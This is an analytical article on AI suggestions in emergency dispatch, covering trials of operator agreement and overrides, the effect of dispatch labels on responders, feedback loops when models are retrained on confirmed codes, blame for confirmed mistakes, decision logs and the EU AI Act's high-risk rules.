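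In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested a Norwegian model on 2,980 recorded calls to the centre in Bergen. It recognised 81.0% of strokes and correctly ruled out stroke in 79.6% of other calls. It also detected 9 of 14 strokes that the centre had missed. The model used hospital records and prescriptions as well as the words of the call, so it could give an operator information that the caller had not.

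Strokes made up 23% of these calls but are much rarer in practice. About 415 of the 56,000 or so medical emergency calls Bergen handles each year concern strokes that no doctor has assessed first. At the reported rates, the model would correctly flag about 340 of these and wrongly flag more than 11,000 other calls. Iversen and colleagues had not yet tuned the alert threshold, and they call their evaluation exploratory. Still, a model with these error rates would be far more likely to frustrate operators than the Copenhagen alerts were.

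Most dispatch research on language models has used simulations. *DispatchMAS* (2026) describes one in which a language model played the caller and another played the dispatcher. Four physicians then rated 100 of the simulated cases. Because no human operator takes part, such a test can show whether the model gives sensible guidance but not whether anyone would follow it.

Some evaluations from 2026 do involve working centres or their staff. Fotland, Berge and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation*, ran a feasibility study, without random assignment, of how a Norwegian prototype affected operators' performance. *Implementation of an ai-enabled multimodal emergency care system* (2026) compared 587 emergency cases in Anyang, China, before a new system was introduced with 621 after. The median response time fell from 9.8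 to 6.7 minutes, and the share of cardiac arrest patients whose heartbeat returned rose from 18% to 31%. These are large improvements, but the whole emergency system changed at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of suggestions to operators.

Tests on recorded or simulated calls still far outnumber tests on live calls. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found 62 studies of how operators recognise cardiac arrest, and the Copenhagen trial was the only randomised one. Lee, Kim and Chang reviewed the wider field in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (2026) and called for real-world evaluation before routine use.

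### Why the task matters

The two randomised trials measured agreement with the AI in similar ways, though the Copenhagen figures cover only true arrests.

| | Copenhagen | Central Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Is this a cardiac arrest? | Who gets the next ambulance? |
| When the suggestion appears | Unasked, during the call | After the dispatcher presses a button |
| Agreement, suggestion hidden | 90.5% | 54.0% |
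| Agreement, suggestion shown | 93.1% | 80.9% |
| Difference (95% confidence interval) | 2.6 points (−1.6 to 6.8) | 26.9 points (22 to 32) |
| Disagreements in which people switched | About 27% | About 58% |

Much of the gap arises because operators in Copenhagen, working alone, would have disagreed with the model on fewer than one in ten of these arrests, so the alerts could change few decisions. The share of disagreements in which operators switched to the model's answer also differs, but the Copenhagen figure is so uncertain that the true value could be anywhere from zero to above the Swedish one.

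Some of these decisions are easier for a person to check than others. An operator who sees a cardiac arrest alert can ask whether the patient is awake and breathing, and the answers often show whether the alert is right. A dispatcher deciding which of two moderately ill patients is worse off has no such question to ask, and has usually spoken to neither. Without the scores, Swedish dispatchers did only slightly better than chance at this. Following a suggestion is more tempting, and more reasonable, when a person has so little information to judge from.

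The consequences of a mistake may matter as well. A Copenhagen operator who accepted a false alert sent an ambulance and a doctor to someone who did not need them. In Sweden, a wrong choice made the sicker patient wait longer, but both patients were still due an ambulance.

Neither trial tested prompts like Seattle's, which suggest lowering the response. The callers these prompts concern resemble the Swedish patients, because their conditions seem mild and are hard to compare by phone. The prompts would therefore probably influence staff strongly, unless fear of blame outweighed that influence. Spangler and colleagues excluded patients whom nurses had referred to care without an ambulance, because mistakes would have put those patients at greater risk.

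## When operators override a suggestion, are they right?

In the Swedish trial, dispatchers who saw the software's choice of patient rejected it about one time in five. Each rejection may have corrected a mistake or caused one. Letting operators reject suggestions protects callers only if they reject wrong ones more often than right ones.

### Two rates to compare

Let w be the share of wrong suggestions that operators override, and r the share of right ones they override. In the earlier example of 100 urgent calls, operators overrode six of the 20 wrong suggestions and three of the 80 right ones, so w was 30% and r about 4%. Accepting every suggestion would have left 20 patients under-triaged, and the overrides reduced that to 17.

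Suppose operators at another centre also made nine overrides but picked the calls at random. On average, they would override about two wrong suggestions and seven right ones, and under-triage would rise to about 25. Both centres would have the same override rate, so the rate doesn't measure whether overrides help. It doesn't measure the AI's influence on operators either.

It isn't enough for w to be somewhat higher than r. If the AI is right on a share a of calls and there are only two codes to choose from, overrides beat simple acceptance only when

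w / r > a / (1 − a).

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, overrides correct more calls than they spoil only if operators override wrong suggestions at more than four times the rate they override right ones. In 100 calls, operators who overrode 30% of the wrong suggestions and 10% of the right ones would correct six calls and spoil eight. At 95% accuracy, the rate for wrong suggestions has to be more than 19 times the rate for right ones, so a more accurate AI is harder for operators to improve on.

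The share of overrides that turn out to be right can mislead when urgent patients are rare. In the Finnish data from Salminen and colleagues, 99 of the 2,260 dispatches with a C code met the criteria for urgency. If operators had upgraded half of those 99 and 5% of the rest, about 50 upgrades would have been right and 108 unnecessary. Two thirds of the overrides would have been wrong, even though operators would have been ten times as likely to upgrade an urgent patient as any other. These overrides would have done net harm if all errors count equally, but net good if one missed urgent patient counts as much as three unnecessary responses.

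### Upgrading the protocol's code in London

The Medical Priority Dispatch System, a scripted protocol from 1978, has levels named Alpha to Echo. Echo is the most urgent, so the order is the reverse of Finland's. In London, software recommended a level based on the caller's answers, and operators could raise it.

People connected with the protocol compared a year of London calls that operators had raised from Charlie to Delta with calls that had stayed at Charlie. If the operators had noticed something the protocol missed, the upgraded patients should have been sicker. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often ambulance crews found a cardiac arrest or took the patient to hospital as an emergency. Upgrades to Echo gave a similar result. The researchers concluded that the protocol was more accurate than individual operators' judgement.

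That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The odds ratio for emergency transport was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 2.33, so the upgraded patients' odds could have been anywhere from about a third of the other patients' odds to more than twice as high. For cardiac arrest, the upper limit of the interval was 41. The data give no sign that operators chose well, but with intervals this wide, good choices could easily have gone undetected.

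Crews' decisions may also be an imperfect standard for judging overrides. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, write as the protocol's "stewards" and object to another study's account of its over-triage. They argue that many decisions about treatment and transport are independent of the need identified at dispatch, especially when a patient who seemed at risk proves stable on examination. Similarly, a London operator may have had good reason to upgrade a man who could barely speak, even if the crew found him sitting up and talking. This problem would probably hide a real difference between the groups rather than reverse it.

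### Dutch nurses and their triage software

The Dutch evidence is more favourable to overrides. Outside office hours, people in the Netherlands can phone a primary care line, where a nurse supervised by a GP assesses how urgent the problem is. She picks one of 56 main complaints and enters the caller's answers, and software generates an urgency level. She may raise or lower it, often after asking the GP. Her position is much like that of an operator who sees an AI suggestion, although the software uses rules written by experts, so this is not a test of AI.

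In *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020) studied recordings of 1,269 calls about possible strokes and traced the patients' final diagnoses. The nurses overruled the software in 541 calls (43%), raising the urgency in 364 and lowering it in 177. In *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024) did the same for 1,833 callers with breathing trouble. Nurses overruled 553 of those suggestions (30%). Spek and colleagues also cite results for chest discomfort. In each cell below, the first figure is for the software alone and the second is for the final decision.

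| Complaint | Seriously ill patients given a high enough urgency | Other patients given a low urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Possible stroke | 72% → 86% | 48% → 40% |
| Chest discomfort | 73% → 86% | 43% → 34% |
| Shortness of breath | 56% → 54% | 61% → 65% |

In the stroke calls, overruling the software gave about 100 more seriously ill patients a fast enough response and sent about 45 others an urgent response they did not need. Raising the urgency more often doesn't fully explain this result, although it would catch more serious cases even if the nurses picked calls at random. To catch as many at random, they would have had to raise about half of the calls the software rated low, and the figure in the last column would have fallen by about 24 points instead of eight.

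Erkelens and colleagues suggest that overruling made triage safer without compromising efficiency, because the confidence intervals for the two efficiency figures, 48% and 40%, overlap. But overlap is a poor test when both figures describe the same patients. Efficiency probably did fall, though many people would accept that in return for the gain in safety.

For shortness of breath, by contrast, nurses lowered the urgency more often than they raised it, and the change in the share of seriously ill patients rated urgent was not statistically significant. Based on the published counts, the software misclassified about 731 patients as high or low urgency, and the final decisions misclassified about 673. The 553 overrides therefore produced a net reduction of only 58 misclassified patients, although some of them moved a patient within the high or low group and could not have affected this count.

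Spek and colleagues offer a possible reason. Missed heart attacks account for many of the worst incidents on these lines, so a caller with chest pain may make nurses more anxious and more willing to overrule the software. With stroke symptoms, nurses presumably know that a serious cause is common. If so, some of the benefit came from knowing that a type of call is dangerous rather than from noticing something about the particular caller. Changing the software's rules could provide that part of the benefit without any override.

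The nurses also consulted the GP in 59% of the stroke calls, and a GP took part in 47% of the calls about breathing. An emergency operator with 90 seconds, however, will often have nobody to ask.

The recordings also showed that in around 20% of the stroke calls, the nurse had evidently overruled the software without entering the new urgency. The nurse might promise to send an ambulance immediately when the urgency on record was still to see the patient within three hours. Three GPs who didn't know the diagnosis had to decide what the final urgency had been. A centre that relied on its software log would have counted many of these overrides as acceptances.

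### Review by a second clinician

Some services let someone who did not take the call override the software's suggestion. Fogelson, Russi and colleagues (2026), in *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety*, followed a nurse phone line in the American Midwest whose nurses could ask an emergency physician for a second opinion. The physician agreed with the software's recommendation in 56% of 15,196 consultations, lowered the urgency in 34% and raised it in 10%.

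About 2.5% of the patients whose urgency the physician lowered went to an emergency department within 72 hours and were then admitted, kept for observation or transferred, compared with about 7% of patients for whom the physician agreed with the software. Physicians may have picked lower-risk patients to downgrade, but the advice itself also affects the figure, because patients who are told they needn't go to hospital are less likely to go and so less likely to be admitted. Among patients who did go, the two figures were much closer, at about 8% and 10%. Fogelson and colleagues did not measure deaths or missed diagnoses, so the study can't show how many of the 5,164 downgrades were safe.

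England's NHS 111 line has a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Staff without clinical training assess patients first, and clinicians then reassess about half of them, according to Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*. Both stages use decision software. *Clinician-led secondary triage in England’s urgent care delivery* found that the first stage had underestimated some potentially life-threatening calls, and that clinicians raised the urgency of some calls by several levels.

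The American physicians rarely spoke to the patient and relied mostly on what the nurse told them, so they mainly contributed medical knowledge rather than new facts about the caller. A call-taker with much less medical training might not be able to make the same kind of override.

### Overriding when events are complex

*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), a study from Ben-Gurion University, found that as medical emergencies became more complex, dispatchers made less use of a system that automatically assigns ambulances. Yet one of the main reasons for buying such a system is to get help in difficult situations.

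The dispatchers may have been right, since a complex event may involve facts the system doesn't take into account, such as a blocked road or several patients in different places. But they may also have abandoned the system just when they most needed it. The published summary does not report whether their manual choices were better, and the pattern of use alone can't show this.

To see why, suppose the system makes the wrong choice in 10 of 100 simple events and 40 of 100 complex ones. A dispatcher overrides 5% of its choices in simple events and 50% in complex ones, without knowing which choices are wrong. She will override 41% of the wrong choices and 23% of the right ones. If every override turns a right choice into a wrong one and the reverse, she corrects about 20 choices and spoils about 35, even though she overrides a larger share of the wrong ones. Knowing that the system makes more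 errors in complex events is a good reason to look more closely, but a poor reason to override unless she also has some way to tell the good choices from the bad.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an unusually direct test of whether people notice wrong suggestions. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from public records about the family. The highest-risk cases are also labeled "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

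For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared both versions with what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

The tool changed which reports workers investigated, although they investigated about 45% both before and after its introduction. Among cases that the recalculated scores put in the mandatory group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

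The workers also overrode the tool more often when it was wrong. They declined to investigate 34% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, and 43% of those that carried it by mistake. The rate for correctly labelled cases must therefore have been below 34%, so w exceeded r even though an override required a supervisor's approval. Still, workers investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled cases, a higher rate than the average for all reports. Some of those families may have warranted a visit for other reasons, because "wrong" here means only that the label differed from the one the model should have produced.

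Workers coped better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have been mandatory at about the same rate whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low. When the displayed score was too high, their decisions showed no such clear pattern except at the top of the scale. They seem to have avoided errors of omission more reliably than errors of commission.

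Later visits to the families suggest that the operators' judgement was good. After these visits, social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated cases with an underestimated score of 11 to 15, compared with 15% of other cases in the same range.

Workers did not need to know about the fault to do this. They had heard the report and could open the records themselves, which still showed a family's history where the software had turned it into a zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to read the records before the score existed, and wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The study was retrospective, so it could not test which of these advantages mattered.

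An emergency operator has only some of the information she needs to check a suggestion. If the transcription software drops the "not" from "he's not breathing properly", she has heard the caller say it and can correct the mistake. But she usually has no other record to check the caller's account against, so if the caller wrongly says that the patient is breathing normally, both she and the software may get it wrong.

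### Overrides that make decisions worse

In other settings, people who could override software have often made worse decisions than the software alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a model's predictions still made less accurate decisions than the model, and an experiment in which people overrode highly reliable predictions.

In the Swedish dispatch trial, too, refusing the software's suggestions seems to have slightly reduced dispatchers' accuracy. Judging by the trial's figures, the software's first choice was the sickest patient, or tied for sickest, in about 72% of situations. Dispatchers who could see that choice sent the ambulance to such a patient in 68%, though seeing it still made them more accurate than dispatchers who worked without it. They may have had good reasons for refusing that an early warning score doesn't reflect, such as a patient in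 severe pain.

Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges overrode a low or moderate score more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more. Both patterns widened the racial gap in who went to jail. A fair tool would not have prevented this, because the increase came from judges' decisions not to follow the scores.

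On the Allegheny hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable pattern. Investigations of the highest-risk cases rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children, and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. Fogelson and colleagues report that downgraded patients who later came to an emergency department were more likely to be African American than those for whom the physician had agreed with the software. But the difference was small (2.4% against 2.1%), and the comparison leaves out patients who stayed at home.

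An emergency centre could check for this by calculating w and r separately for different groups of callers. If operators override a suggested slow response for callers who sound articulate and worried, but accept it for callers who struggle with the language, their final say protects the first group at the expense of the second, and overall accuracy might not change.

### What the operator has to know

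An override helps when it rests on information that the software lacks or has misread. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) shows how much this varies within a single job, that of specialist dispatchers who decide whether to send a critical-care team. They first choose which calls to look into, using information already in the call system, all of which software could also have. Later they draw on live sound from the scene, sometimes video, and the availability of teams, and their decisions shift when every team is busy. A dispatcher who rejects a suggestion at that stage may well have information that the software lacks. The dispatchers also said they would want to see the intermediate steps behind a suggestion, which would help them spot what it had left out.

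The new information also has to be strong enough to outweigh the software's record. Suppose the AI suggests a slow response for the father with chest pain and is right in 80% of calls like his. Then the son mentions that his father has gone grey. If callers report this in 40% of the calls where the suggestion is wrong and 5% of those where it is right, the sign is eight times as common when the suggestion is wrong. That exceeds the ratio of four needed to outweigh the AI's 80% accuracy. The chance that the suggestion is wrong rises from 20% to 67%, so the operator should override it. Weaker evidence could also justify a faster response, because missing a heart attack is worse than sending an ambulance urgently when it isn't needed.

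But if the AI had already processed the remark about his colour and still suggested a slow response, its record on calls like his would already include that sign, and she would be counting the same evidence twice. To justify overriding the suggestion, she would need other evidence, such as the strain in his breathing over the phone or the answer to a question that nobody had asked yet. An operator who doesn't know which of the caller's words the software has used cannot tell whether the remark adds new evidence.

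## What happens to the AI's influence after the operator confirms?

When the operator accepts the AI's suggested C for the father with chest pain, the C becomes her decision. It can then affect what the crew expects to find, how the centre judges and retrains the AI, and who is held responsible for a mistake.

### What responders expect when they arrive

Schafer, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Gatekeeping Justice*, studied emergency communications in three American counties. In all three, the dispatch software attached a preset response to each type of call, including its priority and the number and type of units to send. An operator who confirms a call type therefore confirms that entire response unless someone changes it.

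The label also tends to reach responders more reliably than the details behind it. Call-takers can add notes, but dispatchers may leave some out when radio traffic is heavy, and police officers cannot safely read them while driving. Responders may therefore receive the label without the note that the caller was unsure. Officers told Schafer and colleagues that they rely on dispatch details to prepare but verify them on arrival because some turn out to be wrong.

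*Lights and Sirens* (Gillooly, 2022) measured how far officers' own assessments follow the call-taker's priority code. It analysed 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults at a centre in southeast Michigan, where chance largely determined which call-taker answered. Some call-takers gave high-priority codes to the same types of calls much more often than other call-takers did. An earlier conference paper (Gillooly, 2019) put the gap between the two ends of the range at 30 percentage points. According to a summary by the Council on Criminal Justice, if a call got a high-priority code because of who answered it, officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to give it a high-priority code too.

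Officers' perceptions may explain only part of that effect. An officer may keep the dispatch code because changing it takes effort, and a call-taker who picks alarming codes may also write alarming notes.

An experiment by Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, gets closer to perception. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, he put 306 serving officers through a firearms simulator. They came from 18 agencies, according to the Inlander. All of them heard a dispatch call about a possible trespasser, and some also heard an update, chosen at random. The university's release, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), gives the results for officers who then saw the man quickly pull a phone from his pocket:

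| Update from dispatch | Officers who shot him |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| He appeared to be holding a gun | 62% |
| He appeared to be talking on a phone | 6% |

The wrong update more than doubled the error rate, and the correct one cut it by about four fifths. When Taylor spoke to officers afterwards, they often attributed their decision to the movement of the man's hand, and none of them mentioned the dispatch information.

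A label can also hide how uncertain the original report was. In *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public*, Gillooly (2020) traced the 911 call that led to the arrest of the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr. in 2009. The caller was unsure what was happening, but the call-taker recorded it as a break-in in progress. The officer who responded found Gates at his own home and arrested him six minutes later, after an argument. One case can't show that a more cautious label would have prevented the arrest. But an operator who accepts an alert for cardiac arrest may hide uncertainty in the same way if the crew receives "cardiac arrest" without the software's 55% probability estimate.

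Evidence about medical responders is more limited. *Reasons for bias in ambulance clinicians’ assessments of non-conveyed patients* found that a dispatch text can give crews a preconceived opinion of the patient. The review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* found only three studies of anchoring.

Better data is available from hospitals. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 visits to American veterans' emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. After adjustment for other differences, doctors tested for a blood clot in the lungs in 8.8% of visits where the triage nurse's note mentioned heart failure, compared with 13.4% where it gave only the symptom. Among patients who were tested, the test came about 15 minutes later if the note mentioned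 heart failure. Yet the two groups were about equally likely to be diagnosed with a clot within 30 days. Ly and colleagues acknowledge that patients who told the nurse their heart was the cause may have told the doctor the same, so the note may not explain all of the difference.

All these labels came from people, so applying the results to AI is an inference, though a fairly safe one where responders can't tell which codes began as AI suggestions. Gillooly's 42-point estimate also comes from calls whose priority depended on who answered, and a suggestion is most likely to change the code on calls like these. If AI suggestions raised the share of these calls coded high-priority by ten points, and the same effect applied, the share that officers themselves coded high-priority would rise by about four points. The AI could have a larger overall effect than any one call-taker, because cautious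 and alarmist call-takers partly offset each other, while shared software may push them all in the same direction.

### Marking the AI against its own suggestions

A centre that wants to know how often its AI is right may compare the suggestions with the operators' final codes, because every coded call has one. In the earlier example of 100 urgent calls, the result depends heavily on the standard:

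| What the centre compares the AI with | Suggestions that appear right |
|---|---|
| Codes entered with the suggestion on screen | 91 of 100 |
| Codes entered with the suggestion hidden | 82 of 100 |
| The patient's true condition | 80 of 100 |

The first comparison counts 14 of the AI's 20 errors as correct because operators confirmed them. It also counts three correct suggestions as errors because operators overrode them. If operators never overrode the AI, it would score 100%. A rising score could therefore mean that the AI has improved or that operators have stopped checking it.

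Retraining the AI on the confirmed codes can make the errors permanent. These codes contain 17 mistakes, one fewer than the operators' unaided codes, so they look like slightly better training data. But 14 of the 17 match the AI's mistakes, compared with 10 of the 18 in the unaided codes. Suppose that in all 20 calls the AI got wrong, the caller said the patient had "pulled something". The unaided codes were right for half of these calls, but the confirmed codes are right for only six. A model that learns the most common code for such calls will suggest a slow response again.

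In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues describe how repeated updating can lead a model to predict its own earlier outputs instead of the patient's condition. They found that various learning techniques could not handle the problem because the errors are systematic. Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem either. In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models trained with 25% of their labels wrong still seemed to perform well when the test labels contained the same errors. *I.M. Matters* (2023) reports on a simulation in which retrained hospital models did worse than the original in every scenario. How quickly a dispatch model deteriorated would depend on how often operators override it and how often the developer retrains it.

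Codes assigned before the AI was introduced are not a neutral standard either. *Coding Bias* (Pandey, 2024), a preliminary study of calls in Columbus, Ohio, compared similar descriptions of domestic conflicts that might involve a gun and found that call-takers and dispatchers were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use the label "person with a gun" when the person involved was not white. A model trained on such codes could learn to suggest that label, and each confirmation would then look like independent support for it.

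Ambulance crews' findings help make the evaluation less circular because the crew has examined the patient. *Reorganisation of the Basic Life Support Segment* linked dispatch codes to crews' clinical findings, as Salminen and colleagues did in Finland. Measurements such as pulse and blood oxygen are a better standard than the crew's suspected diagnosis, because the crew has already seen the code and it may influence their diagnosis.

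The study by Ly and colleagues shows why later hospital records matter too. Emergency doctors diagnosed a clot during the visit in 0.08% of patients whose note mentioned heart failure and 0.23% of the others, but the 30-day records show no such difference. Doctors had initially diagnosed fewer clots in the heart failure group because they had looked for them less often. Someone who checked the notes against only the initial diagnoses would wrongly conclude that the words "heart failure" identified patients at lower risk.

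An AI can affect even the outcomes used to judge it. Adam and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly labels an intensive care patient as terminally ill. Doctors switch to palliative care and the patient dies early, so the model appears to have been right. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests that removing outcomes the model may have affected could reduce this contamination of the training data. But if operators see a suggestion on every call, this could leave almost nothing to train on. A centre could instead keep hiding the suggestion on a small random share of calls, but operators would lose whatever help it gives on those calls.

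The largest gap concerns callers who never get an ambulance. *Beyond Clinical Acuity*, a study of ambulance patients with heart disease, notes that only later contacts, hospital records and deaths can show whether it was safe not to take a patient to hospital. Schafer and colleagues found that most calls not passed to a dispatcher were missing from the dispatch software's records, and Seattle stops tracking callers once they reach its nurse line. An audit based only on crews' findings would therefore detect unnecessary ambulance trips more easily than cases where an ambulance was needed but not sent.

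### Who answers for a confirmed mistake

Suppose the father was having a heart attack and dies before the ambulance arrives. The dispatch record contains a C, a time and the operator's name. Investigators who start from this record will ask why she entered a C, but may never ask what was on her screen.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over what the system did. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

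In the 100-call example, all 17 under-triage errors would appear in the records as operators' mistakes, although the AI's suggestions caused four of them. The five errors that the suggestions prevented would appear as operators' good decisions, so the records would also hide the AI's benefit.

Even when no AI is involved, inquiries can examine only the person closest to the incident. Gillooly found that after Gates's arrest, two official reports concentrated on how the officer had behaved at the house, and nobody investigated the call-taker's decisions. She considers the officer's conduct important, but only part of the explanation.

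The opposing argument is that someone has to answer for the decision. If the operator, the centre and the software company can each blame the others, the son may find that nobody has to explain why help came late. The operator heard the call, had the authority to refuse the suggestion and can give her reasons.

That is a good argument for recording her name and asking her to explain, but a weaker one for blaming her. She did not choose the 90-second limit or the pre-filled code, and she may not have known that the software had misheard the caller. Blame should depend on what she could have noticed and done in the time she had, and the centre and the company should answer for the parts they controlled. Lawsuits may already reach beyond the operator. Pamela Hogan's estate, for example, sued the city of Seattle and its ambulance contractor. Elish's warning may apply more to discipline inside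 the centre, where managers decide how far an inquiry goes.

The operator's explanation may also leave out the suggestion, just as Taylor's officers left out the information that had changed their decisions.

### What a decision log needs to contain

According to I.M. Matters, the researchers who ran the hospital simulation recommended tracking how and when predictions influence clinical decisions, because most proposed remedies for contaminated data require this information. Ordinary dispatch records often lack it. Pandey's data from Columbus, for example, contain only the final code, although dispatchers there can change the call-taker's code before they send anyone.

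To reconstruct the part a suggestion played, a centre would need at least the following:

| What the log holds | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The suggestion, or the fact that none appeared, with the software version | What the operator could have followed, or taken as reassurance |
| How the screen presented it | Whether doing nothing would have accepted it |
| The words the software had processed by then | Whether it had missed or misheard something |
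| Every code entered, with the time and the person | Whether the operator had decided before she saw the suggestion |
| Her response, and her reason for any override | Whether she acted on it or left a default in place |
| The code and notes that responders received | What the crew expected to find |
| A case number shared with crew and hospital records | Whether the response suited the patient |

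The centre should keep the audio as well, because only recordings revealed some of the Dutch nurses' overrides.

In the father's case, the log might show that the C appeared 40 seconds into the call and that the operator accepted it at 62 seconds. It might also show that at 55 seconds the son said his father had gone grey, but the software's transcript omitted the word "grey". A reviewer could then ask the company about the missing word, the centre about the time pressure, and the operator about the seven seconds between the son's remark and her confirmation. If the record contained only her name and a C, the reviewer would direct every question to her.

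Even a complete log usually can't show whether the operator would have chosen a different code without the suggestion, but a randomised trial at the same centre could be used to estimate the probability. If the trial produced the figures in the 100-call example, and suggestions never pushed operators away from the AI's answer, the suggestions would have caused four of the 14 wrong codes that operators confirmed. If nothing else were known about the call, the chance that the operator would have chosen the right code without the AI would be about 29% for each of those 14 patients.

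## Does human confirmation take a system out of the EU's high-risk rules?

Giving an operator the final say does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, because the category depends on what the software is for. A system that suggests priority codes for emergency calls is high-risk whether it sends the ambulance itself or an operator must confirm first. The Act permits such systems but requires the companies behind them to control the risks. Human involvement can matter only for a narrow exemption, and the European Commission's examples of that exemption are not entirely consistent.

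### Which emergency systems the Act lists

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, such as education, employment and essential services. As reproduced in *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a blog post by the software vendor RAYVN, point 5(d) covers systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons" (human beings, not companies), systems that dispatch first responders or set their priorities, and systems that triage emergency patients.

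Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains this as the use that the provider, usually the company that develops the system, describes in its documentation, including the context and conditions of use. The provider has to classify the system before selling it, which is before any operator has confirmed or rejected a suggestion.

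The Act covers only AI systems, so a scripted protocol like Finland's may fall outside it. But a system based on written rules can still count as AI. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the Act, includes expert and knowledge-based systems in a list of AI technologies for certification bodies.

### The exemption and its four conditions

Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives in full, exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies when the system meets any one of four conditions. The dispatch examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the Commission.

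| The system is intended to | Possible example in an emergency centre |
|---|---|
| (a) perform a narrow procedural task | Filing call notes into fixed fields |
| (b) improve the result of a finished human activity | Tidying the wording of notes that the operator has completed |
| (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished assessment unless a human properly reviews it | Showing that one month's chest pain codes differed from the usual mix |
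| (d) prepare for an assessment | Finding the centre's guidance on chest pain |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances or behaviour. Software that estimates from the son's account how likely his father is to be having a heart attack seems to fit that description. The Commission doesn't use this argument in its examples of emergency-call systems. If the argument is right, though, almost no tool that assesses how ill an identifiable patient is would qualify for the exemption.

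The Act's preamble explains the phrase "materially influencing". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 53*, some listed systems carry no significant risk because they don't materially influence decisions or don't substantially harm the interests that the law protects. The recital says that a system without material influence has no "impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making", whether a human or a machine decides.

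The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) does not let providers use this as a free-standing test, although it sounds much like influence as a trial would measure it. The guidelines treat the four conditions as a complete list and require a narrow interpretation of them. Even if a flawless trial showed that a system's suggestions never changed a code, the system would still have to meet one of those conditions to fall outside the high-risk rules.

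The Commission reads Article 6(3) as exempting a system only if it meets one of the conditions. A provider could object that the text says "where", not "only where", but the Commission's reading fits the rest of the article better. Article 6(6) lets the Commission add conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, a power it would hardly need if providers could rely on such evidence directly. Article 6(7) requires it to remove conditions if similar evidence shows that people need the protection. Trials of dispatch software could therefore lead the Commission to change the exemption for everyone, but they can't exempt a single product.

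### When human involvement counts

Paragraph 70 of the draft guidelines says that human involvement does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, because it cannot change the system's purpose. Article 14 of the Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if meeting that requirement removed a system from the high-risk category.

Under paragraph 71, the kind and degree of human involvement can help a provider show that its system does only a narrow or preparatory task, or only improves work that a person has already finished. But a provider cannot get the exemption simply by requiring that a human be involved. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft the same way.

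Paragraph 108 is the most important passage for AI suggestions. Output that informs a person's assessment can count as preparatory if it is general supporting information. If the system is meant to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, the Commission considers its role decisive and the task no longer preparatory. So a tool that shows the operator the centre's guidance on chest pain might be exempt, while one that suggests a C for the father would not be. "Decisive" refers to the output's place in the decision, so the system's role is decisive even if the operator rejects every C it suggests.

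This rules out the exemption for most forms of confirmation, because a dismissible pop-up, a pre-filled code and a forced choice all show the operator a recommendation about an individual caller before she has finished assessing the call.

The comparison after entry has a better claim to exemption, because the operator enters her own code before she sees the AI's. It could be seen as improving finished work under condition (b). But the Commission says that an improvement must not produce a substantially different result or change the position of the people affected. If the operator enters a B and the software proposes a C, accepting the proposal would change how soon an ambulance reaches the father.

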